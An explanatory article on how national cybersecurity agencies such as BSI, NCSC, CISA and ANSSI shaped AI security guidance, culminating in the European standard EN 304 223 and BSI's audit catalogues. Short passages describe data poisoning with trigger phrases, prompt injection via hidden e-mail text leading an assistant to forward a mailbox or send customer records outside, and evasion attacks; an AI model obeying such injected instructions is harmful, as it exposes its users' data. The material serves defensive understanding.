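# National cybersecurity agencies as authors of AI security standards

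## What the agencies do and what makes a text a standard

A national cybersecurity agency is the government body that advises on protecting computer systems and, in some countries, supervises their protection. Germany has the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the United Kingdom the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and France the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI). Their older work concerns networks, software and responding to break-ins. Since 2021 they have also published much of the guidance on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack, often with help from AI companies and industry groups. The US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service that also protects government systems, has joined them in this work.

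Most of the guidance is voluntary, but some of it has become part of formal standards or law. The agencies differ widely in how much power they have over companies.

### Attacks on AI systems

BSI's overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from the use of AI to defend ordinary computers and the use of AI by attackers. The guidance deals mainly with attacks on AI systems. BSI considers that existing standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to modern AI systems, because these are structured differently. A programmer writes an ordinary program line by line, and a reviewer can read it. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data and stores it as numbers called weights, which nobody can check in the same way.

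Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. An attacker might edit public web pages that a developer is about to collect, so that the finished model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain phrase appears.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. For example, an attacker could use white text to hide an instruction in an e-mail, causing an AI office assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The damage can be greater with AI agents, which act through tools and accounts as well as producing text.

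In an evasion attack the model stays as it is and the attacker alters what it sees: a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's recognition system read a speed limit. (BSI has worked on AI in transport with Germany's technical inspection associations since 2019, and there the recogniser also has to cope with bad weather and dirty signs, which involve no attacker at all.)

A model can be stolen in two ways. An intruder may copy its weights from a company's server, or a customer may ask a paid service a very large number of questions and train a rival model on the answers.

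### Where the agencies sit and whom they can order

BSI can give orders to companies across much of the German economy. ANSSI has authority over a narrower group of French operators, CISA and the NSA can set binding rules for parts of the US government, and the NCSC only advises.

The NCSC has been part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, since 2016. It publishes advice for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps the victims of serious incidents. It can use GCHQ's information to identify the attacker and find other victims. In its incident brochure, the NCSC tells victims "We are not a regulator" and describes its help as free and confidential. In Britain, sector regulators hold the power to compel, under the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres, managed service providers (firms that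 run other firms' IT) and critical suppliers under those rules. According to the NCSC's statement on the proposals, the bill's new tools would also go to the regulators. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026, with a further stage in the House of Lords due on 7 December. Companies would have to give the regulators and the NCSC first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

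BSI opened on 1 January 1991 and belongs to Germany's Federal Ministry of the Interior. It has about 1,650 staff, according to its *Organisational overview*. BSI protects the federal government's networks, certifies products, develops security standards and advises companies and citizens. It can also warn the public about an insecure product after telling the manufacturer. A warning is not an order, but BSI acknowledges that it may have serious financial consequences for the manufacturer. BSI is not an intelligence service, but by law it supports the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) in dealing with activities that use IT or target IT security.

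BSI's power to bind others grew in steps, according to its own account of its mandate. From 2009 it could write binding security standards for the IT that federal agencies buy and use. From 2015 the law set minimum requirements for operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy suppliers, and made them report serious incidents to BSI. The largest extension came on 6 December 2025, when Germany's act implementing NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, took effect. Until then, BSI had supervised about 4,500 organisations. Euro Security's *NIS-2 implementation* (2025) puts the new figure at around 29,500, while *NIS2 in Germany* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, puts it at around 29,000.

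These companies must register with BSI, manage their security risks and report significant incidents. BSI can inspect them and issue binding orders, according to *Flipping the NIS2 Switch* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act sets maximum fines for two classes of company: €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for "particularly important" entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones, whichever is higher in each case. BSI may check an important entity only when facts point to a breach, according to the statute text in Lexmea's *§ 62 BSIG 2025* (2025). BSI can also impose coercive payments of up to €100,000 to make a company comply, according to the text in Lexmea's *§ 63 BSIG 2025* (2025).

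Before 2025, a firm that ignored an order to fix a security deficiency already risked a fine of up to €20 million under the earlier act, as the BSI told operators at the time. The 2025 change mainly extended the law to more firms. The duties cover all of a company's IT, so whether an AI developer falls under them depends on its sector and size, not on whether it trains models.

CISA is part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Its strongest instruments are "binding operational directives" and "emergency directives", which CISA's *Cybersecurity Governance* says require action from certain federal civilian agencies. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes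 that the directive does not apply to federal contractors. However, agencies must review their contracts with the firms that support or run their systems, so part of the directive's content can reach companies through those contracts. CISA only recommends that other organisations follow its directives. In a press release on an earlier directive about cloud services, CISA said that the directive applied only to federal civilian agencies, but its director at the time, Jen Easterly, urged all organisations to adopt it.

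CISA's *BOD 26-04* specifies that the directives do not cover "national security systems" or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence services. Those are the responsibility of the NSA, a signals-intelligence agency within the Department of War that also protects the government's classified and military systems. A presidential memorandum of January 2022 gave the NSA's director the power to issue binding directives for these systems. Neither CISA nor the NSA has a general power to tell a private AI company how to secure its models. BSI, which cooperates with the NSA within NATO, says its side of the partnership covers only preventive aspects of cybersecurity.

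ANSSI sits under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the French Prime Minister. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale committee hearing summed up its tasks as protecting the state's information systems, supporting "operators of vital importance" (organisations whose failure would endanger the country) and helping to research and promote security technology. A 2013 law already lets the Prime Minister impose security rules on those operators, and ANSSI prepares the rules and checks compliance. Wider powers depend on the French law to implement NIS2, which was due by 17 October 2024. In *NIS2* (2026), Olivier Cadic, who chairs the Senate's special committee on the bill, complained in April that France was still far from meeting that deadline. Under the text debated in the Assemblée nationale, inspected organisations would have to cooperate with ANSSI, and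 a separate sanctions commission would judge breaches.

### How a formal standard comes about

None of these agencies is a formal standards organisation, meaning a body that adopts standards under published rules for drafting, comment and voting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works worldwide, and its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN for Germany and the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom. CEN and CENELEC bring together Europe's national bodies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has members that include companies.

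The details differ from one organisation to the next, but the path is much the same:

1. A member or a committee proposes a new standard and sets out its scope and why anyone needs it. The committee's members then vote on whether to take it up. At ISO a minimum number of countries must also promise experts for the work.
2. A working group writes the draft. Its experts come from companies, public agencies, universities and sometimes civil-society groups. They cast the text as numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.
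3. The organisation opens the draft to comment. National bodies gather responses in their own countries, and the drafters have to deal with the comments they receive.
4. The members vote. At ISO a draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The main ballot runs at the same time as the comment period, over twelve weeks, and a second ballot follows if the drafters make technical changes.
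5. The organisation publishes the standard and later reviews it, at ISO at least every five years, to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

Standards bodies aim for consensus at every stage. They define it as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so it does not require unanimity. ISO's ordinary project schedules run from 18 to 36 months. The resulting standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it mandatory. In the EU, some standards requested by the European Commission, called harmonised standards, also gain a legal effect once they are cited in the Official Journal.

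Agency staff can take part in this process alongside other experts. BSI, for example, contributes to AI work at DIN, ETSI and the International Telecommunication Union.

### How an agency issues guidance

An agency that writes guidance under its own name needs few of these steps. It picks a subject, drafts a text with partners of its choosing, gets internal approval and publishes the text on its website. It may ask the public for comments, but no standards procedure requires this, and no outside members vote on the result.

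The best-known early example on AI is a set of guidelines published on 27 November 2023. According to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC led the work and developed the text with CISA, in cooperation with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. Agencies from 17 other countries then "co-sealed" it, which means they put their names and logos on a document another agency had led, as a sign of endorsement. Co-sealing puts an agency's reputation behind the text but places no duty on companies in its country. The guidelines offer "suggested behaviours" for each stage of an AI system's life.

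Smaller groups can work the same way, as BSI and ANSSI did when they wrote joint recommendations on AI programming assistants. Revision is also easy because an agency can replace its own text whenever it likes. BSI, for example, updates its paper on the risks of generative AI as new kinds of model come within its scope. To make a comparable change, an ISO committee would have to open a new project or an amendment and hold another ballot.

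BSI publishes texts that it calls "BSI Standards" and "minimum standards", though they have not gone through a formal standards organisation's procedure. Their authority comes from the agency and, for some readers, from statute.

### Three signs of a de facto standard

A de facto standard is a text that organisations treat as the norm although no law or formal standards procedure made it one. An agency cannot create one just by putting the word "standard" in a title. Other people's use of the text shows whether it has become a de facto standard, and there are three signs to look for.

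One sign that an agency's guidance serves as a standard is that drafters elsewhere copy its list of threats, its division of the subject into stages, or whole provisions. Guidance can become part of a formal standard this way, as when a British text on AI security became the basis of the European standard EN 304 223. A bibliography entry is weaker evidence, since it may show only that the drafters knew of the document.

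Buyers and auditors ask for the agencies' guidance. A customer may write it into a tender or supplier questionnaire, and a company that wants the contract then has to follow the guidance whatever its legal status. German law encourages this for federal purchases. Under Section 44 of the bill that implemented NIS2, as the Bundestag printed it, BSI supplies technical guidelines and reference architectures, which federal bodies are to take into account when they set requirements for contractors and products. Auditors cannot give an opinion on a system without criteria to measure it against. In 2019, BSI founded a centre of excellence for AI to coordinate work on such criteria and on methods for testing them. The centre's first result was a catalogue of criteria for assessing AI services that run in the cloud.

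These BSI texts are binding because the law refers to them. Section 44 requires federal bodies to meet BSI's minimum standards, and the Chancellery and the ministries must also follow IT-Grundschutz, BSI's general compendium of security measures. Both duties apply to the version currently in force, which BSI publishes on its website, so a new edition changes what the ministries must do without another vote in parliament. BSI must consult the ministries before it sets the minimum standards, and a federal body may depart from them only for good reasons that it documents.

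The ministries are therefore legally required to follow IT-Grundschutz. It can be a de facto standard only for organisations that follow it without a legal duty, such as a private supplier. A law can also make guidance relevant without naming it. The revised BSI Act requires companies to take "appropriate, effective, and proportionate" measures, in Greenberg Traurig's translation, and leaves much of the detail open. An inspector or judge deciding what was appropriate in a given case may consult the agency's published advice.

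## From British guidelines to a European standard

The guidelines that the NCSC and CISA published in November 2023 became a European standard in just over two years. The British government rewrote them as a draft code of practice in May 2024 and issued the final code in January 2025. ETSI published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. More people could comment as the text developed, but British officials had settled nearly all the wording before ETSI's formal procedure began.

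### The 2023 guidelines and their contributors

The NCSC led the work on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Most of the agencies that published it with the NCSC are cybersecurity agencies, but they also include the FBI, the NSA and South Korea's National Intelligence Service.

The NCSC credits 17 outside organisations with contributing, 11 of them companies. Eight of the companies develop AI: Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Databricks and Palantir sell data software, and Scale AI supplies training data. The other six contributors are research organisations: the Alan Turing Institute in London, the RAND think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and the Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology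 and Governance.

The acknowledgements only name the contributors, so readers cannot tell who proposed which passage. All 17 are based in the United States or Britain, although the agencies that signed include those of Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. None of the 17 is a consumer or civil-liberties group. Neither the NCSC's announcement nor CISA's mentions a public consultation, so most other companies probably first saw the guidelines on the day they came out.

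The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The NCSC described the habits of a careful developer in the second person, as in "You know where your assets reside", and used no "shall" provisions. The guidelines are mainly for "providers", meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The NCSC thought providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users usually cannot see or judge the risks.

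In *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Winder quoted Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, who liked the focus on AI but found the guidance "still pretty vague" about practical action. Another expert thought it would help organisations that did not know where to start, but not those that already had decent security.

### A ministry takes over the drafting

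The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a government ministry, produced the next version. The NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, describe the agency as a technical authority, not a policy department, so it was DSIT's job to turn the agency's advice into government policy. The two worked closely together.

DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, published on 15 May 2024, contained a draft code and the government's plan to issue it for voluntary use in Britain, then take it to a standards organisation as the basis of a global standard. DSIT said it had based the draft on the 2023 guidelines.

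It had also commissioned research to support the case for acting. In a survey of 350 British businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% did not know. A literature review by the AI security company Mindgard found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources. A separate risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks on AI systems, but only a few had happened in real life, and the rest were demonstrations. The research provided good evidence that businesses were unprepared, but much less evidence of how often attackers were exploiting this.

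DSIT's draft had 12 principles, and eight of their titles repeat headings from the guidelines word for word, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Monitor your system's behaviour". DSIT also turned the NCSC's descriptions into numbered provisions and named who was responsible for each. For instance, the sentence about knowing where your assets reside became a provision that developers, data controllers and system operators "shall know where their assets reside".

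These roles determine who has to do what. "Developers" create an AI model or system, while "system operators" put one to use in their own organisation or for a client. A hospital that buys and runs a diagnostic system is a system operator. "Data controllers" keep the data intact and decide who may use it. "End-users", such as the hospital's doctors, had no duties in the draft.

The code is voluntary, but an organisation that wants to claim compliance must meet at least all the "shall" provisions. DSIT chose this vocabulary to match the usage of standards organisations because it planned to send the text to ETSI in September 2024.

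### The 2024 consultation

Anyone could respond to the draft online, by post or by e-mail between 15 May and 9 August 2024. The NCSC's slides also mention 12 workshops. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Individual respondents were mostly security or IT professionals and academics.

Of the 72 organisations that disclosed the location of their headquarters, 54% were British, 26% North American and 11% Asian. Only 7%, or about five organisations, came from the rest of Europe. This is a small share for a text that was to become a European standard, although national bodies in Europe had another opportunity to comment in 2025.

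The 123 responses included ten from industry or trade associations, nine from membership bodies and five from governments, according to the NCSC. DSIT counted an association that spoke for many companies as one response, so the percentages are a poor guide to how opinion was divided across the industry.

DSIT's main question was whether respondents agreed with its plan for a voluntary code and an ETSI standard based on it. Of the 116 who answered, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately.

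The question covered the code and the standard together, so organisations that supported only one of them had no suitable answer. techUK (2024), the trade association of Britain's technology companies, reported that some of its members supported the two-part plan, but most of those who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. In the full response, techUK argued that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations rather than prescriptive requirements. It also pointed out that the government had already turned one voluntary code, for connected consumer devices, into law after companies failed to follow it.

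Other professional bodies were more favourable. BCS (2024), Britain's chartered institute for IT, agreed with the main principles and particularly liked matching the code's wording to the future ETSI standard. Across all respondents, support for including each of the 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

Opinion was much more divided on whether the draft was detailed enough. Of the 107 respondents to this question, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT wrote that "a majority indicated that there was sufficient detail", which is wrong because 45% is less than half. Excluding those who did not know would give 58%, but DSIT did not present the figure that way. Even among those who answered yes and added a comment, the most common request was for more detail.

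This mistake matters because DSIT cited the level of support for the existing detail as one of two reasons for not adding sub-provisions to the code. The other reason was that it did not want the code to be prescriptive, which would have been enough without the figures. DSIT put the extra detail in a separate implementation guide instead.

DSIT had little information on costs. Of 65 organisations that answered a question about the code's financial and other effects, 62% expected some, but very few supplied figures. The department replied that the benefit of preventing attacks would outweigh the cost, but it gave no estimate of either.

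The government said it chose ETSI over other standards organisations because industry has a key role there, ETSI's standards are free, and its process is usually fast. Some respondents had wanted the government to concentrate on work at other organisations, and DSIT promised to keep following ISO, CEN-CENELEC and the International Telecommunication Union. Britain had already led work on ETSI documents about AI security, including one on the data supply chain.

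### What changed in the final code

DSIT published the final version of its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. It had consulted the NCSC and asked the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, to help keep the code consistent with data protection guidance. The consultation led to many changes, some of which made the code stricter and some looser.

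The largest addition was a thirteenth principle on what happens to data and models when an organisation transfers them to someone else or shuts a system down. DSIT also renamed data controllers "data custodians", because "controller" already has a meaning in data protection law. It rejected requests for provisions on ethics, bias and safety as outside the scope of a security code.

One of the stricter provisions covers cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. A company that downloads a model can compare its hash with the one the developer published. The draft only recommended that developers record hashes or signatures in their documentation. Respondents said developers should release them so that others can check what they have received. The final code therefore requires developers to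 release hashes for the model components they make available.

The final code's provision on hashes still covers less than the 2023 guidelines, in which the NCSC recommended hashes "and/or signatures" for both model files and datasets. The provision mentions neither signatures nor datasets. Unlike a hash alone, a digital signature also shows who produced a file. With only a hash, an attacker who replaced both the model and the published hash would go unnoticed.

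The testing provisions became less specific. The NCSC had said that developers should check a system before release, for example through benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. DSIT's draft recommended both. Some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and noted that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. DSIT then removed both terms and recommended using independent security testers with relevant skills.

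DSIT also changed who has to do some of the work:

- **Testing before use.** In the draft, developers had to validate that their models performed as intended. In the final code, system operators have to test a system before deployment, with support from the developer.
- **Poorly documented components.** The draft required developers who used such components to justify the choice. The final code requires this of system operators.
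- **Informing users.** The draft made developers tell end-users how their data might be used. The final code gives this duty to system operators, and an outside developer has to supply them with the information.

There are practical reasons for this, since a hospital knows its doctors, while the company that trained the model may have no contact with them. DSIT also moved some duties to developers, for example by extending the secure design principle from system operators to developers. Still, these three changes place more of the work on the organisation that uses AI, whereas the 2023 guidelines stressed providers' responsibility because customers often lack the expertise.

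The government's account of the changes is incomplete. The draft recommended that system operators log all inputs and outputs, "in line with privacy and data protection requirements". The final code requires them to log "system and user actions" and omits the phrase about privacy. DSIT described this as a slight amendment to clear up confusion over the words "inputs and outputs", but did not mention that a recommendation had become a requirement.

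DSIT commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from Kainos, a British IT company. John Sotiropoulos of Kainos led the work. He also co-leads a project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security. DSIT, the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office reviewed the guide. It draws on the 2023 guidelines, earlier ETSI reports and other sources, and links the code's provisions to examples of how organisations use AI. OWASP's AI Exchange, a collection of advice on AI security, is among the references for ten of the 13 principles in the later European standard.

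### How ETSI turned the code into a standard

ETSI had reserved numbers for two documents before DSIT published the final code. DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) lists them as TS 104 223, for the code, and TR 104 128, for the implementation guide. DSIT also promised to update the British versions to match whatever ETSI published.

ETSI's members are organisations, mostly companies but also government departments, universities and research institutes. Those based in Europe, including Britain, can become full members, and those based elsewhere can become associate members. Both kinds can work in ETSI's committees. According to ETSI's directives (2026), the heads of member states' national delegations adopt its statutes and rules of procedure.

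Who votes on an ETSI document depends on its type. A technical specification, such as TS 104 223, needs only the approval of the responsible committee, according to an old ETSI slide in the archive of RIPE, a forum of internet network operators. All full and associate members may vote on some other documents. A European standard needs the approval of the national standards bodies.

ETSI's committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence reviewed the British text and published it as TS 104 223 in April 2025, within three months of the final code. In slides on ETSI's work programme, presented at a workshop during Poland's presidency of the EU Council, Scott Cadzow describes the specification as based on the British public consultation. People outside ETSI had not yet had a formal vote on the text.

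The British side wanted to upgrade the specification to a European standard. The NCSC's slides list talks about this with industry, other governments, CEN-CENELEC and ISO. One aim was to align the specification with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

ETSI's *Standards making process* describes how a European standard is made. At least four members must propose the standard. The committee prepares and approves a draft, which the ETSI secretariat checks and sends to the national bodies. According to ETSI's step-by-step description, each body then has 90 days to hold a public enquiry in its own country and pass on the comments. Each country also votes during this period, with larger countries' votes carrying more weight. ETSI's *NSOs Guide*, written for the national bodies, provides for a second vote and for a "standstill", during which these bodies do not publish competing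 national standards on the subject.

The procedure for EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The version history in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) shows that ETSI adopted the standard on the final day. It lists no second vote, so the comments from the national enquiries can hardly have led to more than light editing.

The final British code and the European standard both have 72 provisions, in the same order and with almost identical wording. ETSI renumbered them, changed "your system" to "the system", and removed references to British law and British consumers. It added notes on how developers and system operators relate to the roles defined in the AI Act. It dropped references to documents by Deloitte and Microsoft but kept those by several other companies.

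The European standard retains a few traces of the earlier versions. Its definition of end-users still refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers and others. One provision on checking data refers readers to the clause on infrastructure for rules about open-source models, but that clause contains none. The same reference appears in DSIT's draft of May 2024. The standard also defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. DSIT presumably meant those affected indirectly, but neither it nor ETSI corrected the wording.

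SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that ETSI describes the standard as extensively reviewed. Reviewers could object, and the national bodies voted for the text, but the public record does not show whether they were satisfied with it or found it hard to change a finished draft. ETSI was fast, as the government had predicted. It took about ten months from the final code, far less than an ordinary ISO project, though it also had much less to write.

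After adoption, the national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. In Slovenia, the public enquiry closed on 30 November 2025 and the standard came out on 6 January 2026, according to a catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). The Estonian edition, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, and its entry lists no linked EU directive or regulation. EN 304 223 remains voluntary and did not go through the separate procedure ETSI uses for standards requested by the European Commission.

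The British government and ETSI both call it a global standard. Organisations anywhere can use it, and associate members from outside Europe can take part in ETSI's committees, but only the national bodies that vote at ETSI formally approved it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* presented it favourably, as a useful common framework that builds on the 2023 guidelines and the British code. Most of techUK's contributing members had earlier thought the British code unnecessary.

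### The 13 principles

EN 304 223 groups its principles into five phases of an AI system's life. The first four correspond to the stages in the 2023 guidelines, and DSIT added the fifth after the consultation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement ("shall") and 23 contain only recommendations ("should").

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | With a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
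| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | 5 | 4 |
| Secure design | 2. Design the AI system for security as well as functionality and performance | 9 | 8 |
| Secure design | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks to the AI system | 7 | 5 |
| Secure design | 4. Enable human responsibility for AI systems | 5 | 1 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect the assets | 7 | 6 |
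| Secure development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| Secure development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| Secure development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 |
| Secure development | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication and processes associated with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain regular security updates, patches and mitigations | 4 | 2 |
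| Secure maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | 1 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Ensure proper data and model disposal | 2 | 2 |

The requirements are unevenly spread. All six provisions on the supply chain contain one, but only four of the 15 provisions on human responsibility, testing and monitoring do. For example, the standard requires an organisation to keep logs but only recommends analysing them for signs of an attack.

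Many of the requirements also leave room for judgement. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential model weights, and system operators may consider cost when choosing controls. ETSI has published two companion documents. TR 104 128 is the guide that began at Kainos, and TS 104 216 covers how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard.

### One requirement from 2023 to 2025

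The rule on what an AI system may do to other systems shows how the wording developed. It is especially important for AI agents.

In 2023, the NCSC advised developers whose AI components "trigger actions", such as amending files or sending output to an external system, to apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", including fail-safes outside the AI component if necessary. For example, an ordinary program might stop an AI assistant from deleting more than ten files at once.

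In its May 2024 draft, DSIT made this a requirement for developers and system operators but applied it to permissions instead of actions. The AI system was to have only the permissions it needed to function, and the risks of granting them had to be assessed. A note under the provision repeated the phrase "external AI and non-AI fail-safes if necessary" from the NCSC's guidelines.

In January 2025, DSIT extended the provision to cover data sources as well as other systems. It also removed the note, including the fail-safes. In its response, the government said the added wording clarifies the scope but did not mention the removal. ETSI then copied the provision verbatim into the European standard as provision 5.1.2-6.

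The final version is firmer than the original because it contains a "shall", but it is also narrower. If a company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' e-mails, the assistant needs permission to read customer records and send messages, but not to open the payroll system. The standard therefore requires the company to keep the assistant out of payroll, which limits the damage if an attacker takes control of it through prompt injection.

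However, the attacker could still make the assistant e-mail customer records to an outside address using only its existing permissions. Restricting the assistant's actions could prevent this, for instance by holding any message to an unknown address until an employee approves it. Other parts of the standard may lead a company to add such a check, because they require developers and system operators to design systems to withstand attacks and recommend that they make human oversight possible. But the provision no longer includes the NCSC's explicit 2023 advice to restrict the actions themselves.

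## Germany's BSI, from audit catalogues to a role in law

BSI writes much of its AI material for auditors, whereas the British code tells the organisations that build and run AI systems what to do. BSI has also published advice for those organisations, including a guide to evasion attacks. Its material for auditors usually takes the form of a criteria catalogue, which lists criteria that an outsider can use to assess an AI system or service. BSI issued its first catalogue in 2021, for cloud-based AI services. Catalogues for training data, finance and the federal administration followed in 2025, and in summer 2026 BSI published the draft of a general audit framework called A5. Companies do not have to use any of these. In July 2026, however, a German act gave BSI tasks in enforcing the EU's AI Act, including a part in deciding how inspectors test the security of high-risk systems.

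### AIC4 and cloud services

A company that rents a cloud service cannot inspect the provider's data centre itself. For ordinary cloud services, BSI addresses this with a catalogue of security criteria called C5 (Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue). The provider hires an independent auditor, who checks its security against the criteria and writes a report that the provider can show to customers. An early edition, *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*, has a chapter on this procedure and specifies ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors.

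BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) extends the method to cloud services that use machine learning, such as one that recognises objects in customers' photographs. The criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias.

BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) builds on the C5 criteria rather than repeating them. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires the provider to include attacks specific to AI in that process. An auditor can check this fairly easily, because the provider's list of risks should include data poisoning and note what the provider did about it. A customer usually needs both reports, because AIC4 leaves ordinary IT security to C5.

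Robustness is harder to audit. A robust model keeps working when its inputs change, whether because of bad weather or an attacker. BSI considers it an open question how far robustness can be audited. AIC4 therefore requires providers to analyse what could go wrong if their model is not robust, take measures and tell customers about the remaining limits. Similarly, under the explainability criteria, the provider itself analyses whether its service needs to be explainable and takes measures only if it concludes that it does.

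Two services can therefore both have an AIC4 report even if one withstands attacks far better than the other. BSI warns customers that a report alone does not make a service suitable for their purpose. Customers have to read the report, judge the auditor's qualifications and independence, and bear any remaining risk.

BSI takes no part in the audits. It does not choose the auditors or see their reports, and nobody has to notify it of an audit, so it gets no running count of the providers that use the catalogue. There is no certificate for services that meet the criteria.

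AIC4 is also dated. BSI wrote it with the image classifiers and language-processing systems of the time in mind, and did not focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, though developers now train most chatbots this way. BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria is moving quickly, although its general page on AI still describes the catalogue's criteria as regularly revised.

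The audit firm KPMG presents AIC4 as a way for cloud providers to demonstrate security, robustness and governance in line with the AI Act. An AIC4 report may be useful evidence, but it does not create a legal presumption that a service complies with the Act, as meeting a harmonised standard would.

### What auditors can test

BSI has studied the limits of auditing in yearly workshops with the TÜV association and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. The TÜV companies are private inspection firms, best known in Germany for checking cars. The second workshop, in October 2021, led to a white paper by 21 people. Seven worked for TÜV organisations, three for BSI, three for the Fraunhofer institute and five for other companies, including Microsoft and Siemens. The rest came from the European Commission's research centre and a university in Vienna.

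*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why neural networks are harder to audit than ordinary software. A network can receive so many possible inputs that nobody can test them all. Its behaviour depends on training data, which may contain mistakes or deliberate manipulation. And people usually cannot interpret its inner structure, which makes faults and attacks hard to find.

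To track progress, they proposed a "Certification Readiness Matrix". Its rows are the phases of an AI system's life and its surroundings, such as the organisation that uses it. Its columns are seven properties: security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. They scored each cell from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (a full audit is possible), using the highest score from any of the workshop's ten talks. The matrix therefore shows the best audit possible in principle, not what an average auditor could do.

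Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest because auditors can adapt methods they already use. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs that would allow a full audit were unlikely soon. They roughly estimated the scores from their own experience and planned to work out proper scoring rules within a year. The ranking is plausible even so, and it explains why BSI relied so heavily on analysis and documentation in AIC4.

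One speaker at the workshop suggested building systems that are easier to audit. A team from Vienna and MIT had modelled a small network on the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, and used it to keep a car in its lane. People can follow how such a network reaches a decision, but the car still needed a conventional neural network to process the camera images, so this solved only part of the problem.

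BSI also warned in a 2025 white paper that software-generated explanations of a finished model's decisions have limitations that make their use in official assessments questionable. It wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees that work out how to apply the AI Act.

### QUAIDAL and training data

Data are easier to examine than a finished model, because an auditor can count and compare them. BSI published a draft catalogue for training data, QUAIDAL, in summer 2025. *BSI* (2025), a notice from the Silicon Saxony network, describes the catalogue's aim as turning the AI Act's abstract data requirements into concrete building blocks, measures, metrics and methods. heise online's *Data quality* reports that BSI started from ten criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, and broke them down into 143 metrics and methods. BSI invited comments and released the catalogue in machine-readable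 form so developers can build it into their own tools.

For example, the AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", which an auditor cannot measure directly. Under BSI's more specific measures, developers should record as many relevant characteristics of the target population as possible, weight subgroups deliberately and make sure the data cover rare cases. Checking whether they succeeded then requires a metric. The following one is a textbook example and not necessarily among BSI's 143.

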